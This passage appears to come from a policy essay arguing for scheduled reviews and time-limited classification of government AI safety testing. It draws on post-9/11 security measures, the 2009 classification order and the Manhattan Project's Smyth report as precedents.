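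Permanent laws are not subject to this kind of control. Fiona de Londras, a law professor in the same symposium, gives the example of a United Nations Security Council resolution passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every member state to change its criminal law, and the committees and databases that followed have kept growing. De Londras sees no way to undo these measures, because nobody designed them to be temporary. Floyd concedes that her theory does not cover them, since it deals with exceptional measures. It would not easily cover the NSA's classified testing of AI models either, so Congress would need to schedule reviews of that testing even though nobody has declared an emergency.

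Secrets need their own end dates. Under President Obama's 2009 order, information normally stays classified for up to ten years if officials cannot choose an earlier date, and most historically valuable records become public automatically after 25. Both periods are too long for AI, where a test result can be out of date within months. But officials have a reason to hesitate, because they cannot take back a document once it is published. Under a sensible rule, model weights and working attack methods might stay secret indefinitely, but evidence about whether a system is safe would become public after a few months unless an official gave specific reasons against it.

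The Manhattan Project did some of this planning. While the bomb was still secret, General Groves had the physicist Henry Smyth write a history of the project for publication, under written rules about what it could reveal. The Army released the history on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.
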